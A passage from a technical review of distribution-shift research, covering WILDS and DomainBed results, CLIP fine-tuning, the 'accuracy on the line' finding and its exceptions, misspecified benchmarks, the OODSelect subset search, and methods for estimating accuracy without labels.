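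The comparison somewhat favoured ERM. Koh and colleagues generally chose settings such as the learning rate using ERM and reused them for the other methods. They tuned only the penalty strength for those methods, and tuned nothing for Group DRO. More tuning might have narrowed some of the differences, but probably not the drop from 29.9 to 8.2 on RxRx1.

CivilComments is the exception because its worst groups appear in the training data, so Group DRO can give them more weight when the model does badly on them. On Camelyon17, it can only give more weight to the hardest of the three training hospitals, which may have little in common with the test hospital. CORAL and IRM improved results on CivilComments for a similar reason. The code for both samples equally from every domain, which gives small groups more weight, and their penalties may have contributed nothing.

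Simpler reweighting also achieves much of the gain. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) balanced toxic and harmless comments during standard training and reached 66.6% accuracy in the worst group.

Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, argue that aiming to make features invariant across all domains is itself a problem. They prove that adding domains can never increase the information that the best exactly invariant features carry about the correct answer, and may reduce it. For example, a clue that works in most hospitals must be discarded if it fails in one. In their experiment with a fixed training budget, accuracy on a new domain rose as they added the first few training domains and later fell. The theorem covers only exact invariance, and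 a method that mildly penalises differences between domains can keep some of these clues.

### DomainBed and the choice of validation data

ERM had already proved hard to beat on older datasets. For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz built a test suite called DomainBed and trained 45,900 networks to compare nine methods on seven image datasets. With the same tuning effort for each method, none beat ERM's average by more than one point. ERM averaged 67.0%, CORAL 67.2%, IRM 66.0% and Group DRO 65.5%.

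Their ERM also beat the best published results on the four datasets where they made that comparison. On PACS it scored 85.7%, against 84.5% for the best specialised method. They credit a larger network, stronger data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images) and careful tuning. The result suggests that some earlier gains came from comparing new methods with weak baselines. Specialised methods may still be useful, since they might also improve with the same changes.

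Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* for models that combine inputs such as video and sound. After training 7,402 networks, they concluded that specialised methods offer only marginal improvements over ERM. Some of their results show larger gains. On diagnosing motor faults, for example, a method called MOOSA averaged 78.2% and ERM 69.9%. But it is hard to know which method to pick, because MBCD, one of the strongest methods at recognising actions in kitchen videos, came last on motor faults with 69.1%.

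A developer also has to choose settings without seeing the test domain. One option, ID validation, is to hold back some data from each training domain and keep the model that scores best on it. Another, OOD validation, is to hold out a whole training domain. OOD validation gave worse results in DomainBed, although it sounds more sensible for domain generalisation. ERM averaged 63.8% when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out each training domain in turn, and 67.0% with ID validation.

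Most of that difference comes from Colored MNIST, an artificial dataset on which ERM fell from 52.0% to 34.2%. The averages over the other six datasets were about 69.5% and 68.7%.

Koh and colleagues found that OOD validation worked as well or slightly better on WILDS. Its advantage was largest on Camelyon17, at 4.5 points. It also raised ERM's test score from 29.8 to 31.0 on iWildCam and from 31.9% to 32.8% on FMoW, and made no difference on three other datasets. They suggest that the number of domains may explain the disagreement with DomainBed. Its datasets have only a handful of domains, which can differ as much as cartoons and photos, so one held-out domain may be a poor guide to another. The 32 validation cameras in iWildCam are a much better sample of cameras.

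Camelyon17 has only one validation hospital, and scores there did not predict which method would do best at the test hospital. CORAL and IRM scored 86.2% at the validation hospital, Group DRO 85.5% and ERM 84.9%. The order reversed at the test hospital, where ERM came first and CORAL scored almost 11 points lower. The validation differences were small enough to be noise, but selecting the method with the highest validation score would have meant using CORAL or IRM, the two worst at the test hospital.

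The choice of validation data can also determine whether a method seems to work. On Colored MNIST, IRM scored 51.8% with ID validation, no better than ERM. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings using data from the test domain, IRM reached 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. Good settings for IRM existed, but validation on the training domains did not find them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

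### Unlabelled data and shifts over time

Labels are expensive, but hospitals and camera networks collect many unlabelled images. Sagawa and colleagues tested methods that use the 14.5 million unlabelled examples in WILDS 2.0. Most did no better than ERM. The clear successes were on Camelyon17 and FMoW.

On Camelyon17, much of the improvement needed no unlabelled data. Standard training scored 70.8% in these runs, and adding data augmentation, including random colour changes that imitate differences in staining, raised this to 82.0%. SwAV then reached 91.4%. It first trains the network on unlabelled images to put altered copies of the same image in the same cluster, then trains it on the labelled data. Its ID accuracy was 92.3%, leaving a gap of 0.9 percentage points.

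However, SwAV's unlabelled images came from the test hospital, which makes this unsupervised domain adaptation. The result is encouraging for a hospital that can collect its own slides before using a model, but it is much weaker evidence about how the model would perform at a hospital whose slides were not in its training data.

On FMoW, unlabelled images from the test years helped Noisy Student raise worst-region accuracy from 34.8% to 37.8%. Noisy Student trains a "teacher" model on the labelled data, uses its predictions to label the unlabelled data, and trains a "student" model on both. FixMatch also learns from predicted labels, but it starts using them from the first batch, before the model is accurate. It scored only 32.1% on FMoW and 71.0% on Camelyon17, the latter 11 points below ERM with the same augmentation. Yet FixMatch worked very well when Sagawa and colleagues tested it on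 an older standard benchmark, in which models must adapt from photos to sketches.

For iWildCam, the extra unlabelled photos came from 3,215 other cameras, none of them test cameras, and no method that used them beat ERM's score of 32.2. Sagawa and colleagues also had the true labels for these photos, and training on them raised the score to 44.0. The photos therefore contained useful information that the methods could not extract without labels. The equivalent experiment on FMoW gave 58.7%, but the added labels came from the test period, which removes much of the shift.

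*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) covers gradual change over time. Its five datasets contain yearbook portraits, satellite images, hospital records, news headlines and the titles of research preprints. For example, a title about attacking neural networks once suggested a computer security paper, but later became more likely to indicate a machine learning paper. Performance fell by an average of 20% between the training period and later years, though the datasets, like those in WILDS, had been selected for their large drops.

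None of the 13 methods tested, which included some from continual learning, improved substantially on ERM. Gradual change has no natural boundaries, so CORAL, IRM and Group DRO used overlapping windows of time as domains. The datasets record when each example was made, so a method could in principle learn the direction of change and extrapolate, but methods designed to find what stays constant ignore that direction.

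### Pretrained models and current scores

The larger gains on iWildCam and FMoW have come from starting with a better model. OpenAI's CLIP (2021) was trained to match images with their captions, using a huge collection from the web. It can classify an image without further training (zero-shot classification) by comparing it with short descriptions such as "a photo of an impala".

CLIP does poorly on the WILDS tasks iWildCam and FMoW without training on them. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) reports zero-shot scores of 11.0 on iWildCam's new cameras and 18.7% in FMoW's worst region. Fine-tuning CLIP on each task raises these to 35.6 and 40.2%.

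Fine-tuning can also make a pretrained model worse at tasks it already does well. On ImageNet, it raises CLIP's accuracy from 68.3% to 81.3%, but on ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renderings of the same kinds of object, accuracy falls from 77.7% to 71.3%. A popular remedy, WiSE-FT, averages the fine-tuned model's parameters with those of the original. This works well on ImageNet and its variants, but on iWildCam it scores 33.1 even at its best setting. That is lower than ordinary fine-tuning, probably because the original model is of so little use on this dataset.

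Morelli and colleagues' SAE-FT restricts what fine-tuning can change. It first trains a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks CLIP's internal representation of an image into a short list of recognisable features, such as "ladder" or "red paint". Fine-tuning then penalises the model for using features that were inactive for that image in the original CLIP, but the model can still change how much weight each active feature gets. SAE-FT scored 38.1 on iWildCam and 42.8% on FMoW. A much simpler penalty on any change to the representation also reached 42.8% on FMoW, but only 34.7 on iWildCam.

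Larger CLIP models do better than the medium-sized one used in these tests. Wizwand, a site that collects published scores, lists 46.0 for a large CLIP model fine-tuned with FLYP on its page *Multiclass Classification on iWildCam WILDS 2.0 (OOD)*. FLYP keeps CLIP's original image-and-caption training and writes the labels as captions. The same page lists 41.4 for a large model with standard training, so most of the improvement over the original 31.0 came without a special method for handling shift.

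A self-supervised vision transformer has the highest score, 95.4%, on Wizwand's leaderboard *Medical Image Classification on Camelyon17 OOD WILDS (test)*. The more informative entry may be ERM with targeted augmentation, which alters training images in ways designed around the expected shift and scores 92.1%. Both entries date from 2024, and the iWildCam entries date from 2022.

| Dataset | ERM in 2021 | Later OOD score | What changed |
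|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 70.3 | 91.4 (Sagawa and colleagues) | Augmentation and unlabelled slides from the test hospital |
| Camelyon17 | 70.3 | 95.4 (Wizwand) | Self-supervised pretraining |
| iWildCam | 31.0 | 38.1 (Morelli and colleagues) | Medium-sized CLIP, restricted fine-tuning |
| iWildCam | 31.0 | 46.0 (Wizwand) | Large CLIP, fine-tuned with captions |
| FMoW | 32.3 | 42.8 (Morelli and colleagues) | Medium-sized CLIP, restricted fine-tuning |

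Higher OOD scores don't always mean smaller gaps, because ID scores often rise too. On iWildCam, SAE-FT scored 49.6 on familiar cameras, with a gap of 11.5 points to new cameras, compared with the original 16.0. Ordinary fine-tuning of the same CLIP model leaves a gap of 11.6, so SAE-FT improved the model overall but left almost the same gap. On new cameras, SAE-FT leads the next-best method by one point, which is less than its standard deviation between runs.

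FMoW's worst-region accuracy has risen by more than ten points and is now not far below the 48.6% that the original model reached when its training set included some test-period images. But a CLIP model trained with the same images would probably score above 48.6%, so the CLIP model's true gap is likely larger than this comparison suggests. The gap has nearly closed on only one of the three datasets, Camelyon17.

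### New hospitals and new camera sites

The methods that closed the Camelyon17 gap alter the colours of images, which suits that dataset unusually well because its hospitals differ mainly in how they stain tissue. A hospital whose scanner blurs fine detail, or whose patients have a different mix of tumours, would need a different method.

The shift still lowers the accuracy of a model trained in the standard way as much as it did before. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) repeated the WILDS recipe, choosing the final model with ID data. Accuracy was 96.6% on new images from the training hospitals, 78.7% at one held-out hospital and 67.3% at the other. The 11-point difference between the two held-out hospitals makes it hard to predict accuracy at a third.

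The iWildCam score probably overestimates how well a model would perform in a new region. Because cameras are split at random, a test camera may be in the same forest as several training cameras and photograph the same species. A conservation group starting work in another country would have no training images from nearby cameras. *WildIng* (2026), which proposes a method for this problem, cites three earlier studies to support its claim that wildlife classifiers built on large pretrained models often perform poorly in new locations, despite impressive results in familiar ones. It attributes this partly to fine-tuning, which can reduce CLIP's ability to generalise.

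Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, tested transfer more broadly by fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet and evaluating it on 33 other datasets. They scored each dataset's distance from ImageNet by averaging two measures, one based on images and the other on class names. The fine-tuned model tended to do worse on more distant datasets, with a correlation of −0.76. The image measure alone had almost no correlation with performance (−0.10), while the class-name measure reached −0.61. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from unfamiliar categories, whereas in most WILDS datasets the categories stay the same and the conditions change.

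### When the training data is the web

Whether a test is OOD for CLIP depends on what CLIP was pretrained on, which almost nobody knows exactly. In the mixture notation, pretraining adds a second set of training weights, most of which are unknown. A camera that is missing from the iWildCam training set may have contributed photos to a public website. Even if it didn't, the web contains plenty of other night-time photos of the same species. A high score on "new" cameras therefore can't show whether the model is robust to change or has seen similar conditions before.

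There is some evidence that this matters for the older benchmarks. Son and colleagues cite work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who retrained CLIP on data without images resembling the test domains and found that its out-of-distribution performance got worse. This is the most direct test, but retraining a model of that size is expensive.

Son and colleagues tried an approach that needed fewer resources: they made CLIP "unlearn" DomainNet, a collection of sketches, clip art, paintings and other images. They trained CLIP until its internal representations of DomainNet images were indistinguishable from those of random noise, while continuing to train it on ordinary captioned photos. For comparison, they continued training a control model on the captioned photos alone.

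| Test images | Control | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| DomainNet sketches | 57.2% | 45.5% |
| DomainNet clip art | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| ImageNet photos | 52.0% | 48.8% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 31.5% | 30.7% |

Accuracy fell much more on DomainNet than on ImageNet, where the drop reflects general damage to the model. But it hardly changed on ImageNet-Sketch, a separate collection of sketches. The procedure seems to have removed something specific to DomainNet and left the model's general ability with sketches intact, so the unlearned model only roughly approximates one that never saw a sketch.

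For iWildCam and FMoW, CLIP's very low zero-shot scores make it unlikely that the model had memorised the answers. They don't rule out overlap between the benchmark images and CLIP's pretraining data, since pretraining on unlabelled or badly captioned photos can still give a model useful features. The original benchmark also had this problem, because the standard iWildCam model started from a network pretrained on ImageNet.

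Some researchers avoid the uncertainty by training without any outside data. *Learning domain-invariant features through channel-level sparsification for Out-Of Distribution Generalization* (2026) does so for Camelyon17 and iWildCam, explicitly to avoid bias from pretraining. This guarantees that the test hospital and cameras are new to the model. But such results are weak evidence about pretrained models, which have produced the best iWildCam scores.

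## Does accuracy on familiar data predict accuracy under shift?

Several of the higher WILDS scores came from models that had also improved on familiar data, and the gap between their scores on familiar and shifted data hardly changed. If out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy follows in-distribution (ID) accuracy, developers could concentrate on ID accuracy, which is much easier to measure. A large 2021 study suggested that OOD accuracy often does follow ID accuracy. Other researchers have since found exceptions in real data, and some of them argue that the choice of benchmarks makes the pattern look more reliable than it is.

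### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared ID and OOD accuracy. They trained many models on the same kind of data, varying the type of model, its settings, the number of training examples and the length of training. They tested each model on new ID data and on OOD data, then plotted it as a dot, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical axis. Across all their datasets, they trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers.

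On many datasets the dots fell close to a straight line, a pattern now called accuracy on the line. The fit is best when both axes use the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy $p$ with $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, the point with a share $p$ of the area under a standard bell curve to its left. The scale stretches the high end, because going from 98% to 99% halves a model's errors while going from 60% to 61% hardly changes them. It also has no upper limit, so a straight line on it never predicts an accuracy above 100%.

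Suppose such a line has a slope of 0.7 and passes through the point where both accuracies are 50%. The predicted OOD accuracy is then 81.5% for a model with 90% ID accuracy, 87.5% for one with 95%, and 94.8% for one with 99%. Raising ID accuracy from 95% to 99% adds 7.3 points of predicted OOD accuracy, compared with 6 points for raising it from 90% to 95%.

The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in OOD scores (on the probit scale) that the line accounts for.

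| Training data | Test under shift | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photos in ten classes | A rebuilt test set, CIFAR-10.2 | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | A rebuilt test set, ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, pretrained models | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

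Training for longer, changing the settings or adding more data of the same kind moved a model along the line but not off it. The line usually lies well below the diagonal, so accuracy still drops under shift, but by a predictable amount.

These fits slightly overstate how well ID accuracy guides the choice of a model in practice. They cover models from very weak to very strong, and a wide range makes a high $R^2$ easier to reach. A developer usually chooses among a few good models whose ID scores differ by a point or two, and small departures from the line can then change how those models rank under shift.

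### Effective robustness

Where a line fits well, a high OOD score may only reflect high ID accuracy. Researchers therefore measure how far a model sits above the line, a quantity called effective robustness:

$$\text{effective robustness}(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f)-\Phi\big(a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f))+b\big)$$

The slope $a$ and intercept $b$ come from models trained only on the ID data. On the example line, a model with 95% ID accuracy and 91% OOD accuracy has an effective robustness of 3.5 points. A model with 99% and 94.8% has an effective robustness of zero, though it is the better choice for anyone who only wants the best results under shift. The measure is for researchers who want to know whether a method helps with the shift in particular.

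By this standard, pretraining on ImageNet gave FMoW models no robustness, because it raised both scores but left the models on the line. On iWildCam, pretrained models followed a different line from those trained from scratch. Miller and colleagues conjecture that ImageNet photos, taken from many viewpoints, may prepare a model for new camera positions, whereas satellites always look straight down. The strength of weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) during fine-tuning also affected the relationship between the two scores.

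They also tested ImageNet models on CIFAR-10 without fine-tuning, which is possible because ImageNet includes the same ten classes. These models were not trained on CIFAR-10, so their training did not favour the original test set over a rebuilt one. Their line was closer to the diagonal than that of ordinary CIFAR-10 models but still below it. Part of the usual drop therefore seems to come from training on CIFAR-10 itself, and part from the rebuilt images being harder for current models, though people do about equally well on both sets.

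### Why a line appears, and where it breaks

Miller and colleagues give a simple mathematical case in which a linear trend must appear. Two equally common classes have Gaussian distributions centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ then has ID accuracy $\Phi\big(\theta^\top\mu/(\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert)\big)$. The probit scale inverts $\Phi$ and leaves its argument, which is a signal-to-noise ratio.

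The shift multiplies $\mu$ by $\alpha$, adds a step of length $\beta$ in a random direction $\Delta$, and multiplies the spread by $\gamma$. Putting the new values into the same expression gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}})=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}})+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

The first term is a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$, the same for every classifier. The second differs between classifiers but nearly vanishes, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to any fixed $\theta$. This argument can fail for pretrained classifiers if the extra data carries information about $\Delta$, because $\theta$ and $\Delta$ are then no longer independent.

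A line can also fail if the shift changes the shape of the clouds. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise to CIFAR-10 images. $R^2$ was 0.44 when the noise was equally strong in every direction and 0.93 when it varied across directions in the same way as the images. These results match the theory's prediction, although the theory is far too simple to describe real photos.

The tumour dataset Camelyon17 is their most striking exception. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Neither averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs nor pretraining on ImageNet removed the spread, but strong data augmentation reduced it considerably.

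One possible cause is that image patches from the same slide or hospital resemble each other, so a large test set contains much less independent evidence than its size suggests. When Miller and colleagues simulated this on CIFAR-10 by filling the test set with altered copies of a few images, OOD scores became more variable. Doing the same to the training set had a much smaller effect.

### Models missing from the charts

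If a plot of OOD accuracy against ID accuracy shows only scatter, ID accuracy is an unreliable guide to OOD accuracy. A downward trend would be worse, because improving ID accuracy would then mean losing OOD accuracy. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found downward trends on Camelyon17 and argue that earlier studies missed them because of how those studies selected models.

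They started from ten networks that the WILDS team had trained with different random seeds. They froze all but the last layer of each network and retrained that layer for one to ten passes through the data, with ten further seeds, which gave 1,000 models. Because these models were very similar, the researchers also trained sets of 24 last layers together, with a penalty whenever two layers in a set responded to the same features. This produced a much wider range of behaviour.

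For most of the ten starting networks, OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose through the upper end of its range. Among the more varied models, OOD accuracy often rose with ID accuracy at first and then turned down. Teney and colleagues then plotted only the ordinary models trained for ten passes, combining all ten networks in one chart. The dots formed a vertical stripe with no visible trade-off, as in an earlier study by other researchers.

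The original WILDS results show a similar trade-off. Choosing the Camelyon17 settings with in-distribution (ID) data raised ID accuracy but lowered accuracy at the test hospital.

Teney and colleagues found inverse patterns on four of five further datasets. One was a set of research preprints from Wild-Time, on which ID and OOD accuracy peaked at different stages of training. Another was Waterbirds, an artificial dataset in which the background strongly predicts the type of bird in the training data but not in the test data. They didn't estimate how common such cases are, and their datasets were not a random sample.

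Their evidence is more relevant to how researchers select models. ID validation, which did best in DomainBed, discards any model with slightly lower ID accuracy but better OOD accuracy, so researchers who use it cannot find out whether such models exist. But a trade-off among models of one kind doesn't prove that every model faces it. Teney and colleagues point out that the best methods on Camelyon17 have higher ID and OOD accuracy than any model in their own experiments.

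Wrong labels in the training data can also reverse the pattern. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, used a version of FMoW in which an image's region was a clue to its label, and gave each image a random label with a probability of 0.5. They trained more than 400 models. Among those that fitted all the noisy training labels, higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy. Without the added noise, the relationship was positive.

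To memorise a wrong label, a model has to use details irrelevant to the task. This may barely reduce its accuracy on familiar data, but a shift can change those details and cause errors. Sanyal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a linear model's OOD error has a lower bound that grows with the number of irrelevant features the model uses. More training data doesn't solve the problem, because it brings more wrong labels to memorise. In their linear simulation, adding data raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy.

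A noise probability of 0.5 is extreme, and the reversal on FMoW appeared only when the models had memorised the noise. With smaller networks, stronger regularisation or early stopping, ID and OOD accuracy still rose together, but the correlation was weaker than on clean data.

### Shifts that leave the shortcut useful

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays. Many of the patients with the condition already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis to treat it. A model that looks for the tube can score well and still miss untreated patients, the ones who need a diagnosis. Testing the model on X-rays taken before treatment would reveal the fault, but testing it at a second hospital might not, since doctors there use chest tubes too.

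Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most popular OOD datasets are like the second hospital. The data comes from somewhere new, but the shortcut still works there. They call such a dataset misspecified, meaning that it cannot test whether a model is robust to spurious correlations. For a test to be well specified, a model that uses only stable features has to beat a model that uses everything that helped in training:

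$$\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f_{\text{stable}})>\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f_{\text{all}})$$

An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), gives a condition for suitable tests, which is that the shortcut's correlation with the correct answer in the data must reverse under the shift or become weak enough compared with the noise.

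A small example shows what "weak enough" can mean. Suppose a model must choose between two answers using two features. The core feature points to the correct answer 80% of the time, both in training and under shift. The shortcut is right 90% of the time in training, independently of whether the core feature is right. When the two disagree, the shortcut is more likely to be right, so a model trained in the standard way (ERM) learns to follow it and reaches 90% ID accuracy. A model that uses only the core feature reaches 80%.

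If the shortcut is right 85% of the time under the shift, the model that follows it is again more accurate, at 85% against 80% for the other model. If the shortcut is right only 10% of the time, the model that follows it falls to 10% while the other stays at 80%. The ranking reverses once the shortcut's accuracy drops below 80%, so relying on the shortcut lowers accuracy even at 75%, when it is still far better than guessing.

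The same example can produce a rising or a falling line. Let a model follow the shortcut in a share $t$ of cases and the core feature in the rest, and let $q$ be the shortcut's accuracy under the shift. Then

$$\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}=0.8+0.1\,t,\qquad \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}=0.8+(q-0.8)\,t$$

With $q=0.85$, each extra point of ID accuracy brings half a point of OOD accuracy. With $q=0.10$, each extra point costs seven.

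Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, ran a comparable experiment with a numerical target:

$$y=ax+s\,\mathbf{b}^\top\mathbf{r}+\text{noise}$$

Here $x$ is the causal feature, $\mathbf{r}$ holds the others, and the multiplier $s$ is 1 in training. When $s$ was also 1 in the test, a model with all the features beat one that used only $x$. When $s$ was −1, the order reversed. If the features are independent and have mean zero, the full model's error from $\mathbf{r}$ is proportional to $(1-s)^2$ and the causal model's to $s^2$, so the full model does worse once $s$ falls below one half, even if the shortcut has not reversed.

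Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt found that models using all available features consistently did better on new domains than models restricted to causal ones. In a reply, Machlanski and colleagues attribute this to many of the supposedly causal features having changed their relation to the answer, while many of the others stayed stable. They also point out that non-causal features can be well worth using. Symptoms, for example, help doctors diagnose an illness even though they don't cause it.

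Salaudeen and colleagues found accuracy on the line in most of the leading OOD datasets they checked, and took this as a sign that those datasets are misspecified. They prove that the line disappears when a shift meets their conditions. But a chart can show the line disappearing only if the plotted models differ in how much they use the shortcut.

Suppose every model follows the shortcut half the time and the core feature otherwise, and the shortcut is right 90% of the time ID but only 50% OOD. The models differ only in how accurately they read the core feature, from 60% to 80%. Their ID accuracy then ranges from 75% to 85% and their OOD accuracy from 55% to 65%, and the two rise together in a straight line. Without the shortcut, the models would have scored 60% to 80% OOD, so the shortcut lowers every model's OOD accuracy. A rising line is therefore weaker evidence of a harmless shift when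 the models are all alike, and Teney and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier studies.

### OODSelect: searching for the hidden failures

A dataset with a rising line might still contain many examples on which better models do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, built an algorithm called OODSelect to look for them. It works as follows:

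1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the ID data and measure each one's ID accuracy.
2. Record whether each model is right or wrong on each OOD example.
3. Choose a subset size $S$ and give every OOD example $j$ a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1.
4. Adjust the weights by gradient descent until the models with the highest ID accuracy tend to have the lowest accuracy on the weighted examples.
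5. Measure the correlation again on models that played no part in choosing the weights.

The fourth step minimises

$$\text{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}},\,\text{acc}^{\,s}_{\text{OOD}}\big)+\lambda\Big(S-\sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

The first term is the correlation across models, on the probit scale. The second keeps the total weight close to $S$. Trying every subset would take far too long, and gradient descent finds a good one that may not be the best.

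The table gives the largest subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The "hardest" subset has the same number of examples, selected as those that the most models got wrong.

| OOD data | Selected subset | All examples | Selected | Random | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 55,000 of 71,433 (77%) | 0.85 | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| CivilComments | 25,000 of 52,823 (47%) | 0.98 | −0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
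| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 35,000 of 129,838 (27%) | 0.99 | −0.54 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 60,000 of 146,722 (41%) | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.80 | 0.54 |

The X-ray models learned to classify X-rays as normal or abnormal from four collections of images, and the OOD images come from a fifth. In effect, OODSelect removed the 16,433 images on which better models gained most, and without them the line no longer rose. The CivilComments figure may be too low, because no size was tested between it and 50,000, where the correlation was strongly positive again. Neither Camelyon17 hospital matches the official WILDS test set, which has 85,054 images, so the strong overall correlations don't contradict what Miller and colleagues found on that set.

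### Could a search always find a bad subset?

With tens of thousands of examples to choose from, an optimiser might find a subset on which good models do badly by chance. Testing on held-out models is the best way to rule this out. Salaudeen and colleagues used 60% of the models to select examples, 20% to choose the settings and the last 20% to measure the result. If the selected examples only reflected chance errors by the first group of models, the negative correlation should have disappeared in the last group.

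However, models with similar designs and the same training data make similar mistakes, so a random split doesn't make the held-out models fully independent. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore repeated the test with whole families of architectures kept apart. The negative correlation on chest X-rays weakened but persisted. X-rays were their strongest case, so this result is less reassuring about the other cases.

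Random subsets kept the positive correlation, so a smaller test set alone does not produce the effect. This control is easy to pass because choosing a random subset involves no search. A stricter control would run the same search on new data from the training domains, where the shortcut still works, to measure how much of the effect the search creates.

The hardest examples serve as a control for whether OODSelect simply finds difficult or mislabelled cases. Mislabelling is a serious alternative explanation in a yes-or-no task, because better models disagree with wrong labels more often. At the sizes in the table, the hardest examples gave clearly positive correlations. In many small subsets the correlation was exactly zero, probably because every model got every example wrong, leaving no variation to correlate. At some sizes in between it was moderately negative, such as −0.44 for the hardest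 7,500 X-rays. Mislabelling is therefore unlikely to be the full explanation, but it could be part of it.

OODSelect doesn't always succeed, which is further evidence that the data matters. It found a negative correlation for only 250 of the 3,929 sketches in PACS. VLCS, a collection of ordinary photos, has fewer test images, but OODSelect found a negative correlation for 800 of the 2,656.

The evidence from hospital 5 is much weaker than it appears in the table, because the table reports Pearson correlations, which a few extreme models can dominate. Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the models' order, was +0.28 for the 60,000 selected images. The largest subset for which both measures were clearly negative had 15,000 images, about 10% of the total. For the CivilComments subset, the rank correlation was still −0.73.

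Correlations also don't show how much accuracy falls. The correlation can be near −1 whether accuracy on a subset drops from 71% to 70% or by half as models improve. A developer would want to know the size of the drop before using these subsets as tests.

It is also hard to say what the selected examples have in common. Among the X-rays, 68% of the selected images had the label "Pleural Other", compared with 61% of the full set, a real but modest difference. In wildlife photos, the selected bobcats were often partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while the rejected ones were centred and in daylight. Salaudeen and colleagues also asked AI models to describe the differences, but the results were inconsistent, and one description wrongly called the VLCS photos "x-ray or radiographic".

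### Which shifts should a benchmark contain?

Miller and colleagues established that ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy well for many ordinary models under many shifts, including the one in FMoW. Their critics have shown that this rule can fail badly on real data, and that a good average can hide groups for which it fails. These findings are compatible, and the remaining disagreement is about which shifts matter.

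In the two-clue example, suppose a hospital group expects the shortcut to be right 85% of the time at most future sites and 10% of the time at the rest. Following the shortcut gives higher average accuracy unless it fails this badly at more than one site in fifteen. If it does so at only one site in a hundred, a benchmark built entirely from reversals would lead the developer to choose a model that does worse at almost every site. But average accuracy may be the wrong target in medicine, because being wrong 90% of the time at one site could cause more harm than small gains elsewhere can offset.

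This also limits the criticism that WILDS is misspecified. Koh and colleagues wanted shifts that occur in practice and reduce performance, and they didn't require a harmful shortcut. A high WILDS score can still be good evidence of how a model will perform on similar new cameras or in later years. Some researchers have used it to show that a model ignores shortcuts, but it is poor evidence for that. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend looking for natural events, such as a pandemic, that break old correlations. Tests based on such events would be both realistic and severe.

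### Estimating accuracy without labels

A hospital that wants to use a model usually has plenty of its own images but no labels for them. Several methods try to estimate the model's accuracy from the unlabelled images. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of these methods on 29 OOD datasets with 1,444 trained models.

Average thresholded confidence (ATC) uses labelled ID data to set a confidence threshold so that the share of predictions above it equals the model's accuracy. It then measures the share of predictions on the new data that exceed the same threshold. The Agreement method uses how often different models give the same answer, relying on a finding that agreement between models often follows a line, much as accuracy does. Confidence optimal transport (COT) measures how far the model's predictions on new data are from the mix of correct labels in the ID data.

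The scores below are rank correlations between the estimates and the models' true accuracies, where 1 means a perfect ordering.

| Dataset | ATC | Agreement | COT |
|---|---|---|---|
| RxRx1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| FMoW | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| CivilComments | 0.81 | 0.82 | −0.35 |
| iWildCam | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.80 |
| CheXpert, women who are ill | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.79 |

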